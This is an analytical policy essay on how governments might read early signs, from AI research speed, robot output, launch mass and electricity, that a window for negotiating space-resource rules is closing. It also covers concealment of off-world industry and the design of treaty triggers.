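Outsiders currently see little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speedup of more than a factor of two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

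The public thus learned in November what insiders had thought possible in August. Three months hardly matter in a nine-year negotiation, but the TasteVal multiplier doubled in that time. Anyone can count rocket launches, whereas the earliest signs in AI depend on what a few companies choose to reveal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these signs are also becoming harder to interpret, even with good access to the models.

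### Robots, electricity and chips

Better AI changes industry only when machines can put it to use. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022. The table also gives round figures for electricity and chips.

| Product | Latest annual output | Doubling time at recent growth |
|---|---|---|
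| Humanoid robots | 16,000 (2025) | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 (2025) | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 (2025) | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million (2025) | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million (2025) | 2.7 years |
| Electricity | About 31,000 terawatt-hours (2024) | About 18 years |
| Chips, by value of sales | About $790 billion (2025) | About 3 years |

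The humanoid figure is the most striking but the least reliable. Most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, since few can do useful work yet. Growth at this rate would also soon run into a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that level about two and a half years after 2025.

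Denain and Rivière also think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million humanoids working around the clock would work as many hours as about 42 million full-time workers, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce. The estimates mostly leave out robots that help build other robots and assume that people run the expansion, so they could be much too low in a fast takeoff.

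Revenue from chip sales is a poor guide to the number of chips sold, because expensive AI processors raise the total. Electricity output is easier to interpret and almost impossible to hide, but it is a late indicator. Its growth can also reflect ordinary development, as in China, where output grew by more than 10% a year for much of the 2000s for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The industrial explosion

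In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought set out the stages of an industrial explosion. It would begin with AI directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. Eventually, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks.

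AI-directed human labour could transform industry on Earth but would do little on the Moon, where there are no workers to direct. Autonomous factories could operate in both places. A boom in output that still relied on human workers would therefore be an early sign, appearing before self-expanding industry in space.

Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to shorten as manufacturers gain experience. Superintelligent designers would learn more from each robot, but that might help less than it seems. Suppose factories could double every month once the world had built 100 billion robots. Designers who learned ten times as much from each robot would reach that rate after 10 billion, only 3.3 doublings sooner.

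In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses economic statistics to reach a similar estimate for automated factories. The US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann devised a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. Applying that method to American production in 2017, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half of what it made, it would double every 20 months.

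An automated economy would not run short of workers, because it could build robots cheaply. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces work that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous operation.

Binder replies to several objections. Mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would not slow growth much. Oil would run short, but an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels could still double about every two years. Permit requirements might delay construction in one country, but the profits would tempt another to allow it. And if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it and keep up until production had grown twentyfold.

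These replies are weaker when applied to space. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so it includes no delay for physical testing. Lunar industry needs new technology from the start, and its designers have to test it in dust, vacuum and low gravity. The 2017 statistics describe an economy with air, water, roads and repair shops, so its doubling time cannot be applied to the Moon without adjustment. The Moon also has no spare workers to do the last task in twenty. Permits could cause more delay too, because only a few countries can launch heavy cargo, though the governments that issue those permits may be the ones racing.

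Even on Earth, industrial growth would be slow for the first few years. Binder calculates that if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The first doubling implies growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 4% in 2024. Anyone who waited to see an industrial explosion in electricity data could miss much of the time for negotiation.

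### Forecasts of the takeoff

The forecasters mostly disagree about whether today's speed-up will compound. Cotra calculates that if it does, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, or by late 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks AI could fully take over its own development next year, but allows that the estimates may be wrong, that progress may hit bottlenecks or that companies may stop. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet build its own successor unaided and that this outcome is not inevitable.

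A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a later date. With settings that its researcher Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, half of the simulations reach superintelligence by mid-2030. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of those settings with the rate they measured in TasteVal, and the median date moved to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments, and that results from a single chip hold for the largest laboratories.

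These are arrival dates, which do not show how long a takeoff would last. The same substitution bears more directly on speed. With it, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and only about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

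Cunningham and colleagues, however, conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, and Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI will match human cognitive work in 2030 or 2050. Cotra's own argument also gives a reason for caution, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help researchers more each year just to keep the present pace.

A second METR assessment in late 2027 could help show whether the speed-up is compounding. If it is, Anthropic should be progressing at well over twice its earlier rate. A rate still near double would favour the slower forecasts.

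### Two illustrative timelines

Suppose that software takes off fast in both timelines, with AI matching human researchers in 2028 and far surpassing them by 2030. In the slow-industry case, humanoid robot output doubles every year from 16,000 in 2025, and launch mass grows 26% a year from about 3,000 tonnes in 2026. In the fast-industry case, humanoid output doubles every six months, and launch mass doubles every year from 2028.

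In each case, a 100-tonne seed factory reaches the Moon a year after launch mass passes 30,000 tonnes. The factory doubles every year if industry is slow and every three months if industry is fast. Electricity generation starts growing by more than 10% a year in the year after output of humanoid robots passes ten million. All the dates are illustrative rather than forecasts.

| Event | Fast software, slow industry | Fast software, fast industry |
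|---|---|---|
| AI progress reaches four times its 2024–2025 pace | 2027 | 2027 |
| AI matches human researchers | 2028 | 2028 |
| AI is far beyond human researchers | 2030 | 2030 |
| Humanoid output passes 500,000 a year | 2030 | 2028 |
| Humanoid output passes 10 million a year | 2035 | 2030 |
| A lunar plant runs unattended for months | 2035 | 2031 |
| Launch mass passes 30,000 tonnes a year | 2036 | 2030 |
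| Electricity generation grows more than 10% a year | 2036 | 2031 |
| A seed factory lands on the Moon | 2037 | 2031 |
| The lunar factory passes a million tonnes | 2050 | 2034 |

With slow industry, the warning time depends on why the window closes. If governments stop bargaining in 2030 because they can see who leads in AI, the sign in AI progress gives three years' notice. That is enough for a negotiation as quick as those over Antarctica or Intelsat, but slightly too little for one like the Outer Space Treaty. In this case, every sign in space moves after the window has closed. If governments keep bargaining until the factory lands in 2037, humanoid output passing 500,000 gives seven years' notice, while launch mass gives one.

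In the fast-industry scenario, the two possible closing dates are only a year apart. If the window closes when the factory lands in 2031, AI progress provides four years' warning, humanoid robot output three years and launch mass one year. A negotiation as long as the one that produced the Law of the Sea could not finish in time, even if it had opened in December 2026.

The order of events in the table follows partly from the assumptions, because both timelines start with a takeoff in software. If AI progress stalled in 2028, the 2027 sign would have been a false alarm. A government that had responded by drafting a treaty would have lost little, but one that had made large concessions might have lost a lot.

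Slower AI development could lengthen the warning. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. If companies took six years instead of three to get from the 2027 sign to AI far beyond human researchers, negotiators would have enough time to agree on something like the Outer Space Treaty. But the main rivals would have to slow down together, and governments would have to use the extra years to negotiate.

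### A sign of almost everything

A good objection to using AI progress as a sign for space is that the advances that make a lunar factory possible would also transform weapons, medicine, employment and industry on Earth. Faster AI research therefore cannot show that space in particular will be transformed next, and governments would have more urgent work for their diplomats.

AI progress is a useful sign even though it is not specific to space, because a government deciding whether to prepare needs to know how likely the window is to close. Suppose it put the chance of closure by 2032 at 5% and raised this to 15% after AI progress doubled again. The case for preparing would then be three times as strong, even if the chances of many other upheavals had risen just as much.

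Early industrial growth would probably stay on Earth, where sites, materials and customers are nearby. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. If energy use grew in step with output, growth on Earth could continue for just over six doublings, or about six years at one doubling a year, before energy use equalled 1% of that sunlight. A race for the best lunar sites or an early move of data centres into orbit could take industry into space sooner, and one country might dominate on Earth before either happened.

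More specific evidence would have to show AI and robots working on problems that only space presents. A company might assign a large team of AI agents to design a regolith refinery. Like a vacuum-chamber test of a seed factory, that would come before any launch, but the company could keep it private. It would be easier to see AI companies paying more for power in orbit because they could not get permits or land for it on the ground, which would mean that growth on Earth had started to push industry into space.

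## Reading the signs together

The earliest signs mostly appear inside private companies, while the signs anyone can count tend to change late. The table assumes that the window closes once one actor's space industry can expand without outside help. Its lead times are rough because they rest on illustrative timelines and on schedules that will probably slip.

| Sign | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Ease of observation | Ease of distortion |
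|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | Leads by 10 years or more | Leads by 3–4 years | Hard: companies hold the data | Easy: they choose what to publish |
| Humanoid robot output | Leads by about 7 years | Leads by about 3 years | Moderate | Moderate: makers can inflate sales |
| A factory copies itself in a test on Earth | Leads by several years | Leads by about a year | Hard: it could happen in a closed building | Easy to hide, hard to fake |
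| Mass launched to orbit | Leads by 3–10 years | Leads by a year at most | Easy | Hard, but satellites swamp the total |
| Fewer imports per tonne of new lunar machinery | Leads by about 6 years | Coincides | Moderate: needs images and cargo lists | Easy: locally made paving flatters it |
| A lunar plant runs unattended for months | Leads by 2–5 years | Coincides | Moderate | Moderate: people may be steering it |
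| Public orders for lunar refineries | Lead by about 3 years | Lag | Easy, except in China | Hard once a contract exists |
| Applications to license a lunar plant | Lead by 2–5 years | Lag or never appear | Easy where governments publish them | Easy: applying costs little |
| Electricity generation | Leads by about a year | Coincides | Easy | Hard |

In a slow takeoff, every sign appears before the window closes, so governments can wait for evidence that is hard to fake. In a fast takeoff, only the signs in the first three rows are likely to give a year or more of warning. Since no government knows which kind to expect, it makes sense to start small preparations when the early, unreliable signs appear and to save large commitments for better evidence.

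### How far one sign should move an estimate

Suppose a government thinks the window has a 10% chance of closing within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. When it sees a sign, it should update those odds using Bayes' rule, which means multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if the window will close within ten years, divided by the chance of seeing it if the window won't.

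One strong sign would be a factory that copies itself from feedstock in front of independent inspectors. Suppose this would happen in 50% of the futures in which the window closes within ten years and in 5% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so seeing the sign would raise the estimated chance of closure within ten years from 10% to 53% (odds of 10 to 9). There would still be a nearly even chance that the window stays open for that period.

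Launch mass and lunar budgets are weaker signs, and Starship can increase both. Suppose Starship flies cheaply and often in 90% of the futures in which the window closes and in 30% of the others. Suppose also that if it does, launch mass has an 80% chance of tripling and lunar budgets independently have an 80% chance of doubling, because governments can afford more on the Moon. If it does not, each has a 10% chance.

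A tripling of launch mass then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% if the window is closing and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% if it is not. The ratio is 2.4, which raises the estimate to 21%. The budget figure has the same ratio. The correct way to combine the two signs is to use the probability of seeing both together, which is 57.7% if the window is closing and 19.9% if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 a second time would wrongly raise the estimate to 38%.

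| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| Launch mass triples | 2.4 | 21% |
| Launch mass triples and budgets double, wrongly treated as independent | 5.5 | 38% |
| Launch mass triples and budgets double, with Starship as the shared cause | 2.9 | 24% |
| Certain knowledge that Starship flies cheaply and often | 3.0 | 25% |
| A factory copies itself in an inspected test | 10 | 53% |

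The budget increase adds less than four percentage points to the estimate once launch mass has tripled, because it is mostly further evidence that Starship works. More signs with the same cause could not raise the estimate above 25%, however many there were. A budget for something that cheap launch does not explain, such as a series of lunar refineries, should get its own ratio.

AI could drive several of the signs at once by raising robot output, electricity demand and, through data centres in orbit, launch mass. An analyst should therefore group the signs by cause before combining their probabilities, because signs that share a cause are not fully independent evidence.

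A sign that anyone can produce at will has a ratio close to 1. If companies would announce lunar factories in 90% of the closing futures and 80% of the others, an announcement moves the estimate from 10% to 11%. The absence of a sign is also evidence, but only if the sign would be likely to appear when the window is closing. In the Starship example, if launch mass failed to triple, the estimate would fall to 4%. A government that expected a small seed factory to grow quickly should hardly lower its estimate, since launch mass might stay flat even in that case.

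These ratios can't be measured, because nobody has a record of past closures. If the ratio for the self-copying factory were 5 instead of 10, the estimate would be 36%, and if it were 20, the estimate would be 69%. The arithmetic is more useful for catching mistakes such as double counting than for producing a figure a minister could rely on.

### What a builder could hide

All of this assumes that observers can see the signs. Jordan Stone, whose model of a solar swarm supplied the eightyfold disadvantage of starting late, suggested that the first stages of a swarm could pass for asteroid mining. A builder could turn millimetre-thin collectors edge-on to Earth so that telescopes would hardly see them, or work on the far side of the Sun. It could also leave the collectors in plain view beside the asteroid and say that they powered the mine. Stone doubted that anyone could keep up the deception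 for long.

Turning the collectors edge-on is the least convincing of these ideas. A collector has to face the Sun to work well, and on most orbits its angle to Earth keeps changing. It also gives off heat that infrared telescopes can detect.

A builder could hide behind the Sun for years at a time. If an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit takes 5% longer than Earth to go round the Sun, and telescopes on Earth cannot search within 45 degrees of the Sun, the asteroid would be out of view for about ten years in every 21. But a single telescope elsewhere in orbit around the Sun would expose it, and the builder would still have to develop equipment on Earth and launch it from there.

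Comparing the collectors' area with the mine's power needs could expose the cover story about powering a mine. If extraction took 25 kWh per kilogram, as MOXIE's oxygen production did, a mine producing 1,000 tonnes a year would need about 2.9 megawatts. Collectors that turned 20% of sunlight into electricity could supply that from roughly one hectare, so a square kilometre of them would supply about a hundred times what the mine needed. Stone's doubt therefore seems right for a large swarm, but the cover story could hold for years for a small one, which really would be powering a mine.

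Current tracking would miss much of this. The American Astronomical Society's *AAS Statement on Transparency in Cislunar and Interplanetary Spaceflight Activities* (2024) points out that no rule requires operators to publish the paths of spacecraft sent to the Moon or beyond. A 1974 convention requires states to register orbits with the UN, but they have largely ignored it for deep space. The US Space Force's public catalogue mostly stops at 100,000 km from Earth, about a quarter of the way to the Moon. Some US government-funded astronomical surveys may not publish data containing chance sightings of certain spacecraft.

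In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which catalogues asteroids for astronomers worldwide, announced a new one and deleted it within 17 hours. Astronomy's *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (2025) explains that the object was the Tesla that SpaceX launched in 2018, still attached to its rocket stage. Telescopes had recorded it many times, and an astronomer recognised it quickly because its launch was famous and NASA had its orbit on file. An unannounced spacecraft on a similar path might have stayed in the catalogue as an asteroid.

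Observers do spot thin objects near Earth. Project Pluto's *On-line artificial satellite identification*, a running list of sighted objects that turned out to be artificial, includes an object seen in early 2025 that circled Earth about every 23 hours and had 65 square metres of surface per kilogram. It weighed about a fifth as much as office paper of the same area. Collectors at an asteroid a thousand times farther away would be much harder to spot.

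The US military's Oracle satellites should improve tracking around the Moon, but they won't watch the asteroids. Aviation Week reports that Oracle-M could fly by the end of 2026, though the Space Force was reviewing its launch date. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which is developing Oracle-P to search for unknown or lost objects, was seeking a launch in 2027.

Reporting rules would be cheaper than telescopes. The American Astronomical Society wants the US government to require its agencies and companies to publish their spacecraft's trajectories in one public database and keep them up to date. Criticism alone can have some effect. The mining company AstroForge had planned to keep its target asteroid secret from competitors, but named it in January 2025 after astronomers objected.

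Treaties already contain stronger tools. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), which also covers asteroids, requires states to disclose the location and purpose of any station and to report every year whether the purpose has changed. Other parties may visit after giving reasonable notice. An honest annual report would reveal a mine that had become a collector factory. But few states have joined the Moon Agreement, and a visit to an asteroid could take a year or more to arrange and fly. The Outer Space Treaty, which the major powers have joined, also opens stations on celestial bodies to visitors. Neither inspection right clearly applies to collectors that have left the asteroid and orbit the Sun.

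Inspectors would do better to start on Earth, where they could check cargo before launch and compare what a mine digs up with what it delivers. An operator whose mine delivered almost none of its output would need to explain where the rest had gone.

If one country became dominant on Earth first, inspections in space would not help. That country might have no reason to bargain over the Moon or anything else, in which case the window would close even though none of the signs in space had changed.

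### A trigger at 1% of the world economy

Because signs can be missed or disputed, states could agree in advance on what will happen when a sign reaches a set threshold. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes "if… then" rules for space resources, which might take effect only when an intelligence explosion starts, for example, or when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. MacAskill thinks governments neglect the subject because they consider very rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. That scepticism could make such rules easy to agree to, since a government that thinks they will never apply wouldn't expect to give up anything by accepting them.

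A space economy 1% the size of Earth's is only about 6.6 doublings from matching it. If Earth's economy stayed the same size, that would take just over six and a half years with yearly doubling, or less than seven months with monthly doubling. If Earth's economy doubled every two years while the space economy doubled every year, it would take about 13 years.

Bargaining would probably end well before the space economy was as large as Earth's. If it ended when the space economy reached 10% of Earth's, the 1% trigger would come 3.3 doublings earlier, giving 3.3 years of warning if the space economy doubled every year. That is barely longer than states took to negotiate the Outer Space Treaty.

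More generally, if a negotiation takes N years and the economy doubles every d years, the trigger must be set at 2^(−N/d) of the level at which the window closes. With yearly doubling, a 3.1-year negotiation needs a trigger at 12% of that level, and a nine-year one needs 0.2%. With monthly doubling, even the shorter negotiation would need a trigger below a hundred-billionth of that level. No practical threshold could start talks early enough, so the clause would have to bring into force rules that states had already written.

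A more immediate problem is that sources define the space economy differently. Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) values it at $686 billion in 2025. OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026) gives $550–600 billion, "depending on scope". Novaspace's *Global Space Economy Reaches $626 Billion, Marking a New Phase of Growth* (2026) gives $626 billion, and $236 billion for a narrower "space market". The Satellite Industry Association counts $429 billion, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026).

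The International Monetary Fund projected world output of about $110 trillion for 2024 (Statistics Times, *World GDP*, 2024) and $123.6 trillion for 2026 (Voronoi, *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*). Output in 2025 was therefore probably near $117 trillion, and by common estimates the space economy is already around 0.5% of that.

| What counts as the space economy | Value in 2025 | Share of world output | Doublings needed to reach 1% |
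|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Space Foundation includes | $686 billion | 0.59% | 0.8 |
| The Satellite Industry Association's total | $429 billion | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| Novaspace's "space market" | $236 billion | 0.20% | 2.3 |
| Commercial lunar services, and servicing and manufacturing in orbit | $0.67 billion | 0.0006% | 10.8 |

Most of the money in the larger totals comes from services and devices that people use on Earth. Space Foundation attributes $280 billion to navigation and timing services, such as maps on phones, and another $104 billion to sales of devices that receive navigation signals. Those device sales were about 155 times the total in the table's last row. The lunar part of that row is the revenue of three companies that build landers, none of which earned it by mining. Growth in smartphone sales could therefore trigger a clause about lunar ice if the clause is tied to one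 of the larger totals.

Estimates of the space economy's growth differ as much as estimates of its size. The Space Foundation's figure rose 12% in 2025, while world output has been growing about 6% a year in dollar terms. If both rates continued, the space economy would pass 1% of world output in about ten years, even without any space mining. The Satellite Industry Association's total rose 3%, so by that measure the space economy's share is falling and might never reach 1%.

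These shares also overstate the sector's contribution to GDP because they are based on sales, which include the cost of what a company buys from others. OECD reports that the American space sector had $240.9 billion in gross output in 2023 but added $142.5 billion to GDP. Applying the same ratio to Space Foundation's 0.59% would reduce it to about 0.35%. A negotiator who preferred a wider definition could cite OECD's estimate that satellite services support around 18% of British GDP, which would mean the trigger was met long ago.

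A narrower definition would be better, such as one counting only goods made from material found beyond Earth. But a self-expanding factory might sell nothing for years. National accountants do try to count equipment that a company builds for itself, but they usually value it at cost, which could be very low if robots did all the work.

Economic data also arrive late. The OECD's figures for the United States, published in 2026, cover 2023, and the Space Foundation's total for 2025 appeared seven months after the year ended. If the space economy doubled every month, it could grow from 1% of Earth's economy to 100% before anyone published the 1% figure.

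### Other thresholds, and who certifies them

Physical measures avoid some of these problems.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mass landed on the Moon | Outsiders can count landings | A seed factory weighs less than a crewed base |
| Closure ratio | It directly measures independence from Earth | Only an inspector inside the plant could check it |
| Energy collected beyond Earth orbit | Large collectors and their heat are hard to hide | It would miss a small nuclear-powered factory |
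| Speed of AI research | It comes earliest | Companies hold the evidence, and space may not be affected |

A threshold for landed mass is hard to set because the cargo for NASA's planned base would outweigh the equipment for Metzger and colleagues' seed factory. An ordinary base would exceed a 40-tonne threshold, and a 500-tonne threshold would miss the factory. Negotiators could count only mining and manufacturing equipment, but then they would need to see the cargo lists.

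The closure ratio, by contrast, measures the right thing, but a company could keep it below a 90% threshold by importing parts it was able to make itself.

Energy looks like the best physical measure. Reaching a threshold of one gigawatt beyond Earth orbit would take nearly four square kilometres of collectors at 20% efficiency. Power would then have to double 14.3 times to match the 20 terawatts that people now use, which would take more than a year even if it doubled every month. Excluding Earth orbit avoids counting data-centre satellites, which SpaceX expects to start deploying as early as 2028, but it would also leave the most valuable orbits around Earth without rules.

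Different places may need different measures of resource use. Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* that people use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while growth remains exponential. They would measure use by mass for most asteroids but by surface area for planets and large moons. Miners of helium-3, which lies near the surface, would prefer a limit on mass because it would let them strip a much wider area.

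Elvis and Milligan put their "tripwire" at an eighth of the solar system because that is three doublings from exhaustion. At 3.5% growth a year, roughly the historical rate for iron, it would leave 60 years to adjust. They reject an earlier line because small errors in the growth rate build up over time, and people might accuse its supporters of raising a false alarm. Over a century, an economy grows 19-fold at 3% a year but 31-fold at 3.5%. Their tripwire is designed to prevent depletion and would come far too late for bargaining, because an actor that already used an eighth of the solar system would hardly need anyone's consent.

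A clear threshold doesn't help if the wrong party decides whether it has been crossed. In January 2026, for example, SpaceX's board granted Elon Musk a billion shares that depend partly on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the board certifies when he has met the conditions, and SpaceX's prospectus states that his voting power lets him choose a majority of the directors. Shareholders can accept this arrangement when they buy the stock, but rival states would not let the leading space power decide for itself whether it had crossed a threshold.

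COPUOS would be a poor judge too, because it works by consensus and any member could block the finding. Under the Moon Agreement, a third of the parties can request a review conference, which goes ahead if a majority agrees. The agreement also obliges the parties to set up a regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible", but it doesn't define that point with a number, and the parties have not yet designed the regime. A better clause would set a measurable threshold, let independent observers certify when it is reached, and put a default set of rules into force immediately. The rules should also cover equipment already in place, or companies would rush to build before the threshold is reached.

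Even a well-drafted clause could fail if the leader refused to obey it. The leader is more likely to comply while it still needs imported chips, foreign customers or other states' recognition of its title, which is a reason to set the trigger low.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A low trigger will produce more false alarms, and the harm they do depends on how governments respond. If acting on a false alarm does harm F and ignoring a real one does harm M, a government should act once the probability of closure exceeds F/(F + M). Drafting rules or publishing trajectories would do little harm if the alarm were false, so M might be 99 times F, and a 1% chance of closure would justify acting. For a temporary ban on exclusive sites, M might be 9 times F, which puts the threshold at 10%. For permanent rules on ownership and sharing, a mistake in either direction could be equally harmful, so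 the threshold would be 50%.

By that standard, the 24% estimate in the Starship example would justify a temporary ban but not a permanent regime. The self-copying factory would just about justify both.

Poor early rules might discourage useful projects, or confirm the first arrival's claims and make them harder to challenge. If the rules covered ice and metal but not sunlight, governments might believe they had dealt with the problem. False alarms would also make later warnings easier to dismiss.

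A missed alarm could do much more harm than a false one, and the harm may be permanent. MacAskill warns that whoever takes unclaimed resources first could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting superiority. Elvis and Milligan expect restrictions to be far easier to adopt before competing interests exist. If states adopt a bad rule, several of them can still demand a better one, but that may no longer be possible once a single state controls most of the industry.

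Expiry dates limit the harm from acting on a false alarm, so acting makes sense even at a lower probability that the window is closing. MacAskill suggests that major laws should lapse unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. For space resources, the second kind of limit would be dangerous, and a fixed number of years would be safer. If the rules expired after three doublings of off-world energy use, and energy use doubled every month, they would lapse in three months, just when the leader had the least reason to renew them.

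MacAskill also proposes small additions to laws that states are passing anyway, such as a clause that makes claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people would object to such a clause today, and it would do almost no harm if the window turned out not to be closing.

States will weigh these harms differently. A latecomer could lose nearly everything from a missed alarm, while the likely leader might gain from one. The two could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about when to act. They would find it easier to agree on a threshold for action while neither was sure of leading.
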